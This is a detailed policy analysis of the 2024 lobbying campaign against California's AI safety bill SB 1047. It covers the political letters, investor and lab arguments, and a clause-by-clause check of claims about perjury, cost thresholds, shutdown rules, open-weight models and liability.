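Part of Lofgren's letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) closely resembles Li's article. Lofgren wrote that making developers liable for misuse would lead them to stop releasing open models, and that kill switches would "decimate the ecosystems" around AI models. She argued that no entrepreneur would build on a system that its developer could turn off at any moment. a16z had been making the liability argument since June, when Midha's Q&A said that the bill held developers responsible for "the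 downstream use or modification of their models".

Li's article is still an unlikely source for Lofgren's letter. Lofgren did not cite it, and her staff would have had about a day to turn it into three pages with footnotes. She cited a paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, a federal report that advised against restricting such models for the time being, and news coverage of Meta's decision to withhold a model from Europe, but nothing from a16z. Her first objection also differed from Li's. She argued that the science of testing AI was too immature to write into law and that the bill relied on federal guidance that did not yet exist.

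On 15 August, the day of the committee's decision, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) names the others as Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. Khanna had already issued a statement criticizing the bill. The eight wrote that developers could not reasonably control what users did with open-source software, and that trying to might violate users' privacy. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle report, noted that their arguments appeared to echo those of Meta and of investors such as Andreessen.

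This letter did cite Li's article, according to Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024). Lofgren had set out most of her position a week earlier, so the article probably gave her support for a view she already held. It may have mattered more to those of the eight who had not yet commented on the bill.

Four days later Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly, whose district overlapped with Lofgren's. They welcomed some of the changes the committee had made to the bill by then but still wanted it defeated. To explain how they had reached their view, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) credited the science committee's Democratic staff, many of them scientists and engineers, and cited fifteen hearings since 2019 in which AI risks had been a major subject. They said the people their staff regularly consulted included academics, civil society groups, open-source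 developers, companies and venture capitalists.

So a16z's arguments could have reached Lofgren, though she and Eshoo did not name any firm. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a fierce attack on the veto, claims that a16z "appears to have the ear of Lofgren". It also describes Google as a major donor to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, and a Guardian opinion piece drew attention to Lofgren's ties to Google. If these connections influenced her, the evidence points to Google at least as much as to a16z. Members of Congress from Silicon Valley would also have heard complaints about the bill from many constituents unconnected to either company.

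Lofgren and Eshoo also relied on some sources that had little in common with venture capitalists, including testimony by Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticizing AI companies' claims, and a paper in which Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe question how the AI safety field defines its problems. Researchers in this tradition often see talk of AI catastrophe as a distraction from existing harms such as discrimination and fraud. Lofgren makes that complaint in both of her letters. Although a16z wanted lighter regulation and many of these researchers wanted more, a legislator could draw on either to oppose SB 1047.

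The worry about open source also had support independent of the venture capitalists. On 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, three organizations that develop or distribute open software and models, sent Wiener a joint letter. They endorsed the bill's goals and thanked his office for listening, but asked for changes so that it would not harm open-source developers (Mozilla, 2024). Their tone was much friendlier than a16z's.

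Besides writing letters, Lofgren personally contacted state lawmakers before a key vote and urged them to reject the bill, according to White and Korte. They don't say which lawmakers she contacted or whether anyone changed their vote, and the Assembly passed the bill comfortably.

### Nancy Pelosi and the groups that quoted her

Pelosi issued her statement on 16 August, the day after the eight Democrats wrote to Newsom. She was no longer speaker of the House but remained one of the most powerful Democrats in the country, and she was close to Newsom. In *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), she openly relied on the judgment of the House members and Li, whom she described as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher". Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) quotes her calling the bill "well-intentioned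 but ill-informed".

The chain that Lovely describes is well supported at this point, because Pelosi named her sources. Sunny Gandhi of Encode complained in *Setting the Record Straight* that Pelosi had repeated many of the House members' points. Pelosi didn't mention Li's company or a16z's stake in it.

Many people in California politics suspected another motive for Pelosi's intervention. Wiener was widely expected to run for her House seat when she retired, possibly against her daughter Christine. White and Korte write that Pelosi's intervention was "widely seen as an effort to undercut Wiener". Others pointed to her family's technology investments, which The Guardian reports along with a denial from her spokesperson.

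The rivalry could help explain why someone of Pelosi's stature would get involved in a state bill, but she had other possible reasons. She represented San Francisco, where many AI companies and their investors were based, and eight colleagues with no known stake in her succession had just taken the same position. Nobody has produced a private remark or message showing which reason mattered most. She praised Newsom on X less than an hour after the veto, which is consistent with all of these explanations.

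Business groups quickly used the Democrats' opposition. Two days after Lofgren's first letter, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) thanked her in a statement and repeated, nearly word for word, her point about guidance "which does not yet exist". On the same day CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, promoted her letter and Li's article together. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's letter to Newsom (2024) cited Lofgren and Khanna. Lovely reports that OpenAI cited Pelosi and the House members in its letter against the bill.

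The borrowing here is beyond dispute, and it helped the opponents with a political problem. Newsom was a Democrat with national ambitions, and a16z was poorly placed to persuade him because Andreessen and Horowitz had announced in July that they would support Donald Trump. Once Lofgren and Pelosi had spoken against the bill, anyone who wanted a veto could quote Democrats from Newsom's own state.

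There is no public evidence that a16z prompted Li or Lofgren to speak, though the firm had invested in Li's company and its arguments resembled theirs. The firm helped to make those arguments common, but it would be hard to show where Li and Lofgren first came across them.

### Access to Newsom

a16z also had a more direct route to the governor. Lovely wrote, before the veto, that the firm had hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, and Transformer later named him as Jason Kinney. Kinney had worked in California politics since the 1990s and co-founded the lobbying firm Axiom Advisors in 2019. Capitol Weekly (2024), which covers the state government, described him that August as "one of the few folks inside Gavin Newsom's inner circle".

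Lovely wrote his article together with Transformer, so the two reports of the hire count as one source. Neither includes a date or the name of Kinney's firm, though a16z presumably signed its contract with Axiom. White and Korte partly confirm the hire. They report that the bill's opponents hired leading lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to Newsom, but they don't say which lobbyists worked for which clients. a16z probably did hire Kinney, but it is unknown when, or what, if anything, he said to Newsom or his staff about the bill.

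The investor Ron Conway could approach Newsom and Wiener without a lobbyist because he had supported both of them. He had also helped Newsom fight a recall campaign, which gained strength from public anger after Newsom attended Kinney's birthday dinner at an expensive restaurant in November 2020 while asking Californians to avoid gatherings. Astral Codex Ten recounts that Conway rallied technology companies against the recall and gave $200,000 of his own money to defeat it.

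White and Korte count Conway among the wealthy investors who fought SB 1047, and after the veto he promised to work with Newsom on a "responsible and safe AI regulatory framework". His private role is much less clear. Astral Codex Ten writes that he "apparently lobbied" against the bill. Transformer writes that he lobbied hard and threatened Wiener's career, but hedges these claims with "reportedly" and "seemingly". No letter from Conway to Newsom is public, and neither man has described a conversation about the bill.

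His investments don't settle the matter either, because according to Transformer he owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and these companies disagreed about SB 1047. He may simply have shared the common view among startup investors that the state should leave young industries alone.

Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, thought that Conway and other very rich opponents hardly needed to make threats. She told White and Korte that a governor considering a run for president would be frightened to have angered so many technology donors. If she is right, Newsom could have taken Conway's wishes into account without a phone call, and no document would show it. A later profile in Capitol Weekly describes Conway as someone Newsom listens to "on all things tech" but who tends not to go to the Capitol himself.

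Lofgren may also have had a chance to make her case to Newsom in person. According to Roll Call, she was beside him at the Democratic convention in Chicago, a few days after she and her colleagues had asked him to veto the bill.

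## Were the campaign's claims about the bill accurate?

Wiener and the investors accused each other of misdescribing SB 1047. The legislature amended the bill several times, so the fairest way to judge a claim is against the version in print when it was made. The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) was in print when a16z released its interview with Midha on 6 June and the edited transcript on 19 June. LegiScan dates the next version to 20 June, one day before Y Combinator released its letter, so whoever drafted the letter probably worked from the older text. Wiener replied to both firms on 1 July. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, answered him on 2 August, when the 3 July version was in print (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024).

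### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

Y Combinator's founders claimed that the bill's perjury provision could send developers to jail for not anticipating misuse. Silicon Republic quotes their complaint that no other product faced such a standard. Wiener called the jail claim "a scare tactic". He wrote that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, whether on a tax return or a driver's license application. A good-faith mistake, such as a wrong prediction about a model, is not perjury.

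As of 5 June, the bill's perjury rule applied to certificates that developers would file with the Frontier Model Division, the new state office that would have overseen them. Before training a covered model, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" if it had good grounds to think the model would not be dangerous, and it had to certify those grounds under penalty of perjury. Under the same section, a developer that made a good-faith error still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the bill's other duties. So while the founders' letter was circulating, the bill expressly excused the kind of mistake that the founders said could put them in prison.

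The amendments of 20 June removed the exemption, along with the clause on good-faith errors, but kept the perjury rule. The bill's 3 July version required a company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify each year that the company was complying. The certificate had to describe the critical harms that a model "may reasonably cause or enable" and the risk that the company's precautions would not be enough.

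In August a16z made a narrower argument than the founders had. It accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, though it preferred the legal term "willfulness". It objected that officers would be swearing to judgment calls and might be prosecuted for leaving out some dire consequence, however unlikely. That still seems wrong, because an officer who never thought of a harm, or honestly considered it far-fetched, has not knowingly sworn to anything false. The word "reasonably" also excluded far-fetched harms from the certificate.

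a16z was more convincing about how companies would behave. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, and a certificate that lists everything tells the state very little. The firm cited research on financial reporting in which analysts' decisions got worse once companies disclosed too much. But it also protested that software developers had never had to swear to a product's risks before selling it, and by August SB 1047 did not ask them to. The first certificate was due up to 30 days after a model's release.

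Andrew Ng had made a more careful version of the jail argument in *California's proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk*. He thought the bill's duties were so unclear that developers would not know whether they had complied, and that the threat of perjury would make this uncertainty frightening. He added that relying on expert advice might help a developer show that it had not intended to lie, which concedes most of Wiener's legal point.

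Brian Chau, in From the New World, cited a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that counties might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars jailing people under the wider perjury law. The committee was estimating the cost of extending a felony to a new kind of document, which doesn't suggest that it expected prosecutions for honest mistakes.

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, published two days before the veto, reached the same conclusion as Wiener. It quotes a critic's warning that the state would jail developers "for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research" and explains that a California court could convict someone of perjury only for willfully making a false statement. The founders' claim was false, though an executive might still have hesitated to sign such a certificate. The bill's final text has no perjury provision.

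### Proving that a model is safe

Midha told listeners that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for any of the listed harms, and asked how anyone could prove a negative. A coalition of mostly free-market groups made a similar objection in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, writing that the limited duty exemption would require developers to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models.

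The exemption from the bill's safety rules was optional. A developer that could not qualify for it could still train the model, as long as it followed those rules and no unreasonable risk remained. Midha and the coalition both treated the condition for the exemption as a condition for building a model at all.

The exemption did not require proof either. Until 5 June, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, a demanding phrase that critics could understandably read as requiring proof. The 5 June amendments replaced it with "reasonable assurance" and added that this did not mean full or even practical certainty. a16z released the podcast the next day. Its interviewer asked Midha about the $100 million cost threshold, which the same amendments had introduced, so the firm knew the text had changed.

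Wiener's letter did not answer this claim separately. He described the bill as requiring a safety evaluation and some basic precautions, but no license or permission from the state. By August a16z no longer wrote about proof and instead objected, correctly, that "reasonable assurance" was vague. The bill specified only that the phrase did not mean practical certainty, so developers did not know how much less certainty they needed. Accountants use the phrase to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence, though the bill did not refer to their standards. The legislature later replaced it with the more familiar "reasonable care".

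The firm also complained about the definition of artificial intelligence, which used undefined words such as "outputs" and "environments". Y Combinator had warned that courts might apply the bill to Google's search algorithm or to "pedestrian software". The definition was broad enough to include a search engine, but a developer had duties only if its model also crossed the thresholds for computing power and cost, or was fine-tuned from one that had. Wiener replied that the bill did not use the term "frontier model", which Y Combinator had put in quotation marks. He was right that the term wasn't a legal category in the bill, but it did appear in the name of the new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

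### Startups and the $100 million threshold

Wiener wrote that startups "aren't covered by the bill", because it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) told businesses much the same that July, calling this cost the key figure to watch. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noted that only a new law could change the $100 million threshold.

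a16z called the threshold "largely meaningless", because even early-stage AI startups routinely spent more than that on training. Its evidence was the money that several startups had raised for training. But a company can raise more than $100 million and spend it on several models, on salaries and on running its product, while the threshold applied to the computing power used to train a single model. The firm's evidence that well-funded startups had little left over for lawyers was a news article about OpenAI.

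Midha had also objected that nobody knew which costs to count. The 5 June text resolved most of this uncertainty by counting only the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices, which excluded salaries and the cost of buying data. It did not make clear whether to include failed or earlier training runs, which might have been a problem for a company close to the threshold.

a16z's best point was about fine-tuning. Wiener's slogan that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million was incomplete, as he acknowledged elsewhere in the same letter. Under the July text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model, whatever it had spent. The Frontier Model Division could also have changed that number from 2027, and there was no minimum cost to limit how many companies a lower number would catch.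 a16z exaggerated when it wrote that the division would face no "guardrails", since its rules had to follow the scientific literature and accepted standards. For fine-tuning, though, those were the only limits.

The firm went further, claiming that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. It correctly noted that the definition of a "covered model derivative" set no minimum amount of modification, so even a trivially altered copy counted. But the duties fell on the "developer", which the July text defined as someone who initially trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with enough computing power to cross the threshold. A startup that made a small change to somebody else's model created a derivative without becoming a developer, and the original developer remained responsible.

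A company that spends $150 million on computing power to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations pays $75 million per 10^26 operations. At that price, a startup that fine-tunes a covered open-weight model for $200,000 gets about 2.7 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the fine-tuning threshold. A startup that trains its own model for $60 million gets 8 × 10^25 operations, but the model would not be covered at any number of operations because the startup has not spent $100 million.

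| Company | July text | Final text | Maximum penalty: first violation, then each later one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes a covered open-weight model for $200,000 | Not covered | Not covered | None |
| Trains its own model for $60 million | Not covered | Not covered | None |
| Fine-tunes a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations, for $22.5 million | Covered | Covered | $2.25 million, then $6.75 million |
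| Trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, for $150 million | Covered | Covered | $15 million, then $45 million |

The penalties are calculated by applying the bill's rates of 10 and 30 percent to the cost of the computing power. The figures in the third row assume that a court would count only the fine-tuning and not the original training, but the bill left this unclear.

The third company is the exception to Wiener's slogan. A single $22.5 million round of fine-tuning is far beyond most startups' means, but some of a16z's companies could have afforded it. The bill's final text added an exemption for fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million. At the price in these examples, the exemption would not have helped the third company, and it would have started to matter only after prices fell by more than half.

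The fourth company might also call itself a startup. The bill did not exempt companies for being young, as a16z pointed out, and a two-year-old firm with enough money would have had the same duties as Google. Wiener was right about nearly every startup in California, including almost all that Y Combinator funded, but he was wrong to imply that no startup could ever be covered.

### The shutdown rule and open-weight models

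Y Combinator's founders wrote that the "kill switch" and the safety tests "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". A developer that had to be able to shut down every copy of its model could never publish the weights, because it couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers.

The 5 June text did not require this. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and its copies on machines within the "custody, control, or possession" of the developer or of a company operating a computing cluster. It also excluded models used under standard licenses that the developer did not grant case by case, which seems to describe the usual license for an open-weight model. Wiener replied that the rule applied only to models within the developer's control and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear".

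By then Wiener's description was no longer true. The 20 June amendments had rewritten the definition as a list: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Developer control was now a condition only for derivatives. a16z read that line correctly when it told Wiener that his description did not match the bill, because the rule reached covered models "whether in the control of the developer or not".

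The rest of the bill made a16z's conclusion less certain. An unmodified copy of a covered model counted as a derivative, so a downloaded copy was arguably exempt once it left the developer's control. But the same copy could also count as "a covered model", since it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a judge would have had to choose between the two readings. In their analysis of the bill, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection favored Wiener's reading and assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Still, developers shouldn't have to rely on a staff analysis to learn what a law requires. The final text fixed the problem by adding "controlled by a developer" to the line about covered models.

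a16z's other objections to the rule were weaker. It argued that every developer would need a kill switch, since nobody could know before training whether a model would cross the threshold. Developers do plan their computing budgets in advance, and one that intends to spend $5 million knows it won't accidentally spend $100 million. The firm also compared kill switches to backdoors in encryption, which hackers could exploit. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can shut it down by turning off the servers, and the bill did not require it to build anything into the weights.

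Open-weight developers had more reason to worry about the rules on derivatives. Before releasing a covered model, a developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Derivatives included versions that other people had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the minimum for training a covered model.

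The committee's staff strongly defended the bill but doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after that much fine-tuning, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." They cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. According to OpenAI, fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, which the staff estimated at about 200,000 tokens, or roughly one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training data. The AI Alliance, an industry group that IBM and Meta helped to found, called the bill's requirements "technically infeasible" in a statement reprinted in Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*.

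The bill would have been a serious obstacle for some open-weight models, but it would not have banned them. A developer could have released a model if tests suggested that even altered versions would add little to the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The developer could not have relied on safeguards that users could easily remove, so a more dangerous model might have had to stay private, which was part of the bill's purpose. None of the open models that startups were using in 2024 was large enough to be affected.

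Some critics also warned of liability for ordinary uses. Chau described a model that writes a harmless introductory email, to which a criminal attaches a link to malware. He was working from an older definition that included any combination of a model with other software. His example was very unlikely to qualify under the 5 June text, which counted only harms on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and only if they would have been significantly harder to cause without the model.

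Wiener oversold the bill's benefits for open source, too. He described a new advisory council that would "advocate for and support" open source. The July text created a committee to write guidelines and give advice, including on tax credits that the legislature would have had to pass separately. a16z was right that none of this relieved an open-weight developer of any duty. It was less convincing when it warned that the attorney general might sue developers for ignoring the committee's guidelines, because the guidelines were meant for models that could not cause critical harm.

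### Leaving California

The founders' letter claimed that companies outside California "will be free from this burden as written", which would give developers a reason to leave. Midha thought most startups would have to move to another state or country. Wiener answered that the bill, like the state's privacy laws, applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. A company could avoid it only by not doing business in the world's fifth-largest economy. The Nation (2024) stated this as fact in August.

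The words "doing business in California" do not appear in the operative sections of the June, July or final texts, as a16z correctly pointed out. The bill did not require a developer to have customers, staff or computers in the state. But the founders were also wrong, because the bill had no exemption for companies from elsewhere and, read literally, applied to developers everywhere.

Courts usually presume that a state law applies only to what happens within the state's borders, as a16z noted. It concluded that SB 1047 would not reach developers outside California, so companies could avoid it by moving. That conclusion is probably too broad, because a Texas company that offers a model to Californians is doing something in California. The state would have had a good argument for applying its rules on releasing models to that company. It would have had a harder time enforcing its rules on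 what a company must do before training if the training took place in Texas.

In the same letter, a16z argued that the bill would unconstitutionally burden trade between states. Lawyers often make alternative arguments, but these two conflict somewhat, because the less the law applied outside California, the less it would burden other states.

The firm also offered evidence that companies do leave. California had ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs, and Tesla had moved its headquarters to Texas. None of this happened because of a law like SB 1047. a16z's more relevant example was Europe, where Apple and Meta had said they would withhold some AI products because of EU rules. They avoided the rules by not offering those products to people in the EU, rather than by moving their offices. Wiener said a developer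 would likewise have to stop offering its products in California to avoid SB 1047.

Wiener was confident that no large lab would leave California over the bill. He wrote that "Miami and Austin are not a thing", and reminded the investors that people had made similar predictions about California's privacy law. Because of the veto, his view was never tested. A few companies might have left even if moving gave them no legal advantage, because founders sometimes choose a state for its general attitude to business.

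### New liability

Both sides made mistakes about liability, and Wiener made the larger one. He argued that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. He said SB 1047 would add something "profoundly smaller" because only the attorney general could sue, and only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

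That last condition was not in the bill. Under the June and July versions, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of 10 or 30 percent of the computing cost for any violation from 2026 onward, even if nobody had been hurt. A company could have been fined for failing to write an adequate safety protocol. Only the most drastic remedies, such as ordering a company to shut down or delete a model, required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final text extended this requirement to the percentage penalties, which brought the bill closer to Wiener's description, though the harm still did not have to be catastrophic.

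a16z was therefore right that the bill created new liability, and Wiener's comparison with existing law was beside the point. The bill stated that it did not replace other laws, so a covered developer would have faced both.

The firm's account of existing law was less reliable. It wrote that developers faced little risk from negligence suits because their contracts with users usually barred claims for purely economic losses. But the harms in SB 1047 were mostly deaths, injuries and property damage. Victims of a cyberattack on a power grid, for example, would normally have no contract with the developer whose model the attackers used, and their losses would not be purely economic.

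a16z also warned that startups could suddenly lose access to a model if the attorney general ordered a shutdown. The attorney general could only have asked for one, and a judge would have decided. The conditions were looser than Wiener's talk of catastrophe suggests, however. Injury to one person or damage to property could have been enough, so a company that built its product on a covered model had some reason for concern.

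Midha's complaint that developers would be liable for "any misuse" was also wrong. Under SB 1047, a developer would have broken the law by failing in its own duties, for example by skipping tests or releasing a model despite an unreasonable risk. If it had done what the bill required and a criminal still misused the model, the attorney general would have had no case under the bill. The victims could still have sued under ordinary tort law, as they already could.

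Andreessen Horowitz also objected that competitors might use public records requests to obtain confidential safety reports. The final text exempted protocols and audit reports from such requests. The firm also argued that federal law already punished people who built biological weapons or launched large cyberattacks. It did, but those laws apply to the attackers, while SB 1047 would have applied to the companies whose models they might use.

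### A fixed threshold and cheaper computing

Midha and a16z predicted that the compute threshold would soon apply to small companies. Midha argued that it "would quickly expand to cover many more models" because algorithms were becoming more efficient and computing cheaper.

His premise was sound, but his conclusion doesn't follow. If developers need fewer operations to build a capable model, fewer capable models will cross a fixed threshold, not more.

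Midha's argument does fit an earlier version of the bill. Before 5 June, SB 1047 also covered any model trained with enough computing power that it could be expected to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. As algorithms improved, smaller and cheaper models would have met that test, and in time startups would have built some of them. The 5 June amendments deleted this test and added the $100 million condition. In the interview, Midha said the new condition had "the same fundamental flaws".

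It worked quite differently. Let C be the number of operations used to train a model and p the price of one operation. The model was covered only if both of these were true:

- C > 10^26
- p × C > $100 million

The bill therefore covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations or $100 million divided by p, whichever was larger. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the two thresholds are equal. If the price falls to half of that, a model has to be trained with more than 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered, and if it falls to a tenth, more than 10^27. The company in the earlier example, which spent $150 million to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, would pay $75 million for the same training run if its price per operation halved, and the model would no longer be covered.

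While 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million, a fall in the price of computing brings them within reach of companies with somewhat smaller budgets. This effect ends once the price falls to $100 million. Cheaper computing could never have brought under the bill a company that spent less than $100 million on training its own model, and falling prices could only remove a given training run from the bill's definition.

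In August a16z wrote that at least three existing models exceeded the bill's threshold for coverage, naming Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. It said the number would likely triple within a year. But it had used the figure of 3 × 10^25 operations, which applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Google, Meta and OpenAI had trained these models from scratch, so the threshold was 10^26 operations, which none of the models had reached.

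The firm also compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" by their speed and would apply to smartphones today. It gave the speed of an iPhone 14 as 15.8 trillion operations per second. SB 1047 instead counted the total operations in a training run, and at that speed the phone would need about 200,000 years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26. The export rules that a16z described also had no cost condition like the bill's $100 million minimum, which would have excluded phones.

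The spreading argument did hold for fine-tuning under the July text, which had no minimum cost. At a tenth of the price in the earlier examples, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $2.25 million, which many startups could afford. The $10 million minimum in the final text removed that problem.

Other critics saw that the threshold was more likely to cover too few models than too many. The International Center for Law & Economics (2024), a research group skeptical of regulation, published a coalition letter in June that described two competitors. The first trains a model above the threshold and has to follow the rules. The second trains an equally large one six months later, when computing is cheaper, and would "be subject to no regulation at all". The bill did work this way, because it used prices at the start of training and would not have released the first company when prices fell. The coalition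 exaggerated in saying the first company would be regulated "in perpetuity", since the yearly certificates were due only while the model remained in use. It also worried that state officials would examine companies' accounts to check that their models were below the threshold.

Wiener defended the threshold of 10^26 operations as a clear way to exclude models that were known to be safe. He noted that President Biden's executive order on AI used the same number and that the Frontier Model Division could change it starting in 2027. The Assembly committee's staff wanted this flexibility partly because a model trained with 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold, might one day be dangerous. But the division could not have changed the bill's other condition, that training cost more than $100 million. Once 10^26 operations cost less than that, lowering the compute threshold would have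 had no effect on models trained from scratch. The staff recognized this problem and wrote that the legislature might have to pass another law.

The bill also would not have covered a model trained from scratch with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable or expensive it was, and the state could not have lowered that threshold before 2027. As algorithms improved, more of the strongest models might have fallen below the threshold.

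This supports Midha's view that a fixed number of operations is a poor measure of what a model can do. It does not support his warning about startups, because the risk was that the bill would cover too few models, not too many. The performance test that the legislature deleted in June 2024 might have covered the models the bill missed, but it would also have covered startups' models as soon as they could cheaply match a large 2024 model.

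## How did the AI labs oppose the bill?

Unlike most startups that a16z and Y Combinator had invested in, the labs would have had to comply with SB 1047. Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all opposed the bill under their own names between June and August 2024, after trade associations had made much the same case that spring.

### The trade associations

Two business groups sent letters of opposition in March, before the bill's first hearing. The California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber (2024), argued on behalf of a coalition that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety and that a California law would add to the confusion. It also objected that developers would face "harsh penalties, including potential criminal liability" for breaking rules it considered vague and perhaps technically infeasible. It wanted the state to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology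 itself. CalChamber raised criminal liability three months before Y Combinator's founders drew attention in June by warning of jail.

Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March, focusing on competition. The bill's early versions exempted derivatives of existing models from most of its duties. Chamber of Progress argued that this would favor the largest existing models over new ones and "entrench the largest incumbent players". This was a surprising argument from an association whose backers at its launch in 2021 included Amazon, Facebook and Google.

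That was half right at best. A startup adapting another developer's model would have benefited from the exemption, and Google or Meta would still have had to follow the rules for each new large model they trained. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection did find that a large developer could exploit the exemption by copying its own model to other machines and claiming that the copy was exempt. The committee closed this loophole in June by making developers responsible for derivatives as well.

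On its campaign page, Chamber of Progress also used the prison argument, pointing out that perjury carries up to four years in California. It argued that restricting computer code before publication would violate the First Amendment because code is speech. Meta and IBM's AI Alliance publicly raised concerns about the bill in May, warning that the burden on open-source developers would leave startups with less access to advanced models and make them more dependent on proprietary ones. Meta and a16z were making that argument by the end of June.

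No AI lab or investor was among the nineteen registered opponents listed when the Assembly privacy committee heard the bill on 18 June. The list did include two of the main technology lobbies, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association.

None of the labs testified either, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The two main opposition witnesses were CalChamber's Ronak Daylami and a speaker from a small San Diego company that forecasts weather for farmers and wineries. The speaker conceded that the company's model "would not be covered by this bill in all honesty", but worried that a larger model that small companies had built on might be shut down because someone else misused it. Three days later, Y Combinator released its founders' letter, which likewise made an argument on behalf of small companies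 that also suited large ones.

Google, Meta and Amazon all belonged to CCIA, though an association's position does not show which members asked for it. Michigan Public (2024), carrying an NPR report, counted "trade groups representing Google and Meta" among the lobbyists against the bill. The coalition wrote in CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to the Assembly on 23 August, that many of its members had signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI. Only a small group of AI developers and large technology companies had signed those commitments, so the coalition was telling legislators that it spoke for some of the labs.

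The venture capitalists' trade body, the National Venture Capital Association, eventually joined the opposition. On 6 September it signed a letter from CalChamber (2024), along with CCIA and TechNet, asking Newsom to veto the bill. The groups wrote that startups, small businesses and academics had explained how the bill would hurt "their interests, as opposed to the interests of Big Tech", although Google and Meta belonged to one of the signatory associations. The groups considered the bill beyond repair and offered to support an executive order or a new bill the following year, perhaps based on federal standards.

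Some of the labs' objections were wrong. They complained that "critical harm" included automated phishing campaigns, but the definition covered these only if they caused catastrophic damage. They also compared developers to engine makers who would be "automatically liable" for whatever somebody built with the engine, but by then the bill required developers only to take reasonable care.

### Meta, Google and Microsoft

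Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a five-page letter on a Tuesday in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The date was probably 18 or 25 June, since Meta was not among the opponents registered for the hearing on the 18th. The newspaper described the letter as Meta's first public criticism of state AI regulation.

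Sherman objected that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Industry and governments were still working out how to test models for dangerous abilities, and there were no accepted benchmarks for the tests the bill would require. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2024), which tracks media law, quotes his broader warnings that the bill would make AI "less safe", jeopardize the open-source models that small businesses use, and "introduce regulatory fragmentation".

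He was right that the science of testing was immature. But at the hearing on 18 June, Wiener had agreed to remove the bill's provisions on "covered guidance", which included guidance that the new state office had yet to write. From then on, a developer mainly had to choose its own tests and explain why they were good enough. That carried a different risk, that a judge might later find the tests inadequate.

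Meta had more at stake in the rules on open models than any other American lab. People had downloaded its Llama models more than 300 million times, according to The Markup. In a July essay, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company had benefited from outsiders' improvements to software it gave away, such as the programming tool PyTorch, and argued that open models would spread AI "more evenly and safely across society". Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* quotes the essay and notes that the bill would not have applied to the Llama models Meta released that week. Meta was therefore worried about later, larger models.

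Meta doesn't seem to have wanted a compromise. In early August its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times editorial board that Meta agreed with the bill's goals as Wiener described them but found it "a really hard bill to red line and fix", meaning hard to repair by editing. When the Assembly Appropriations Committee amended the bill a week later, Meta declined to discuss the changes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

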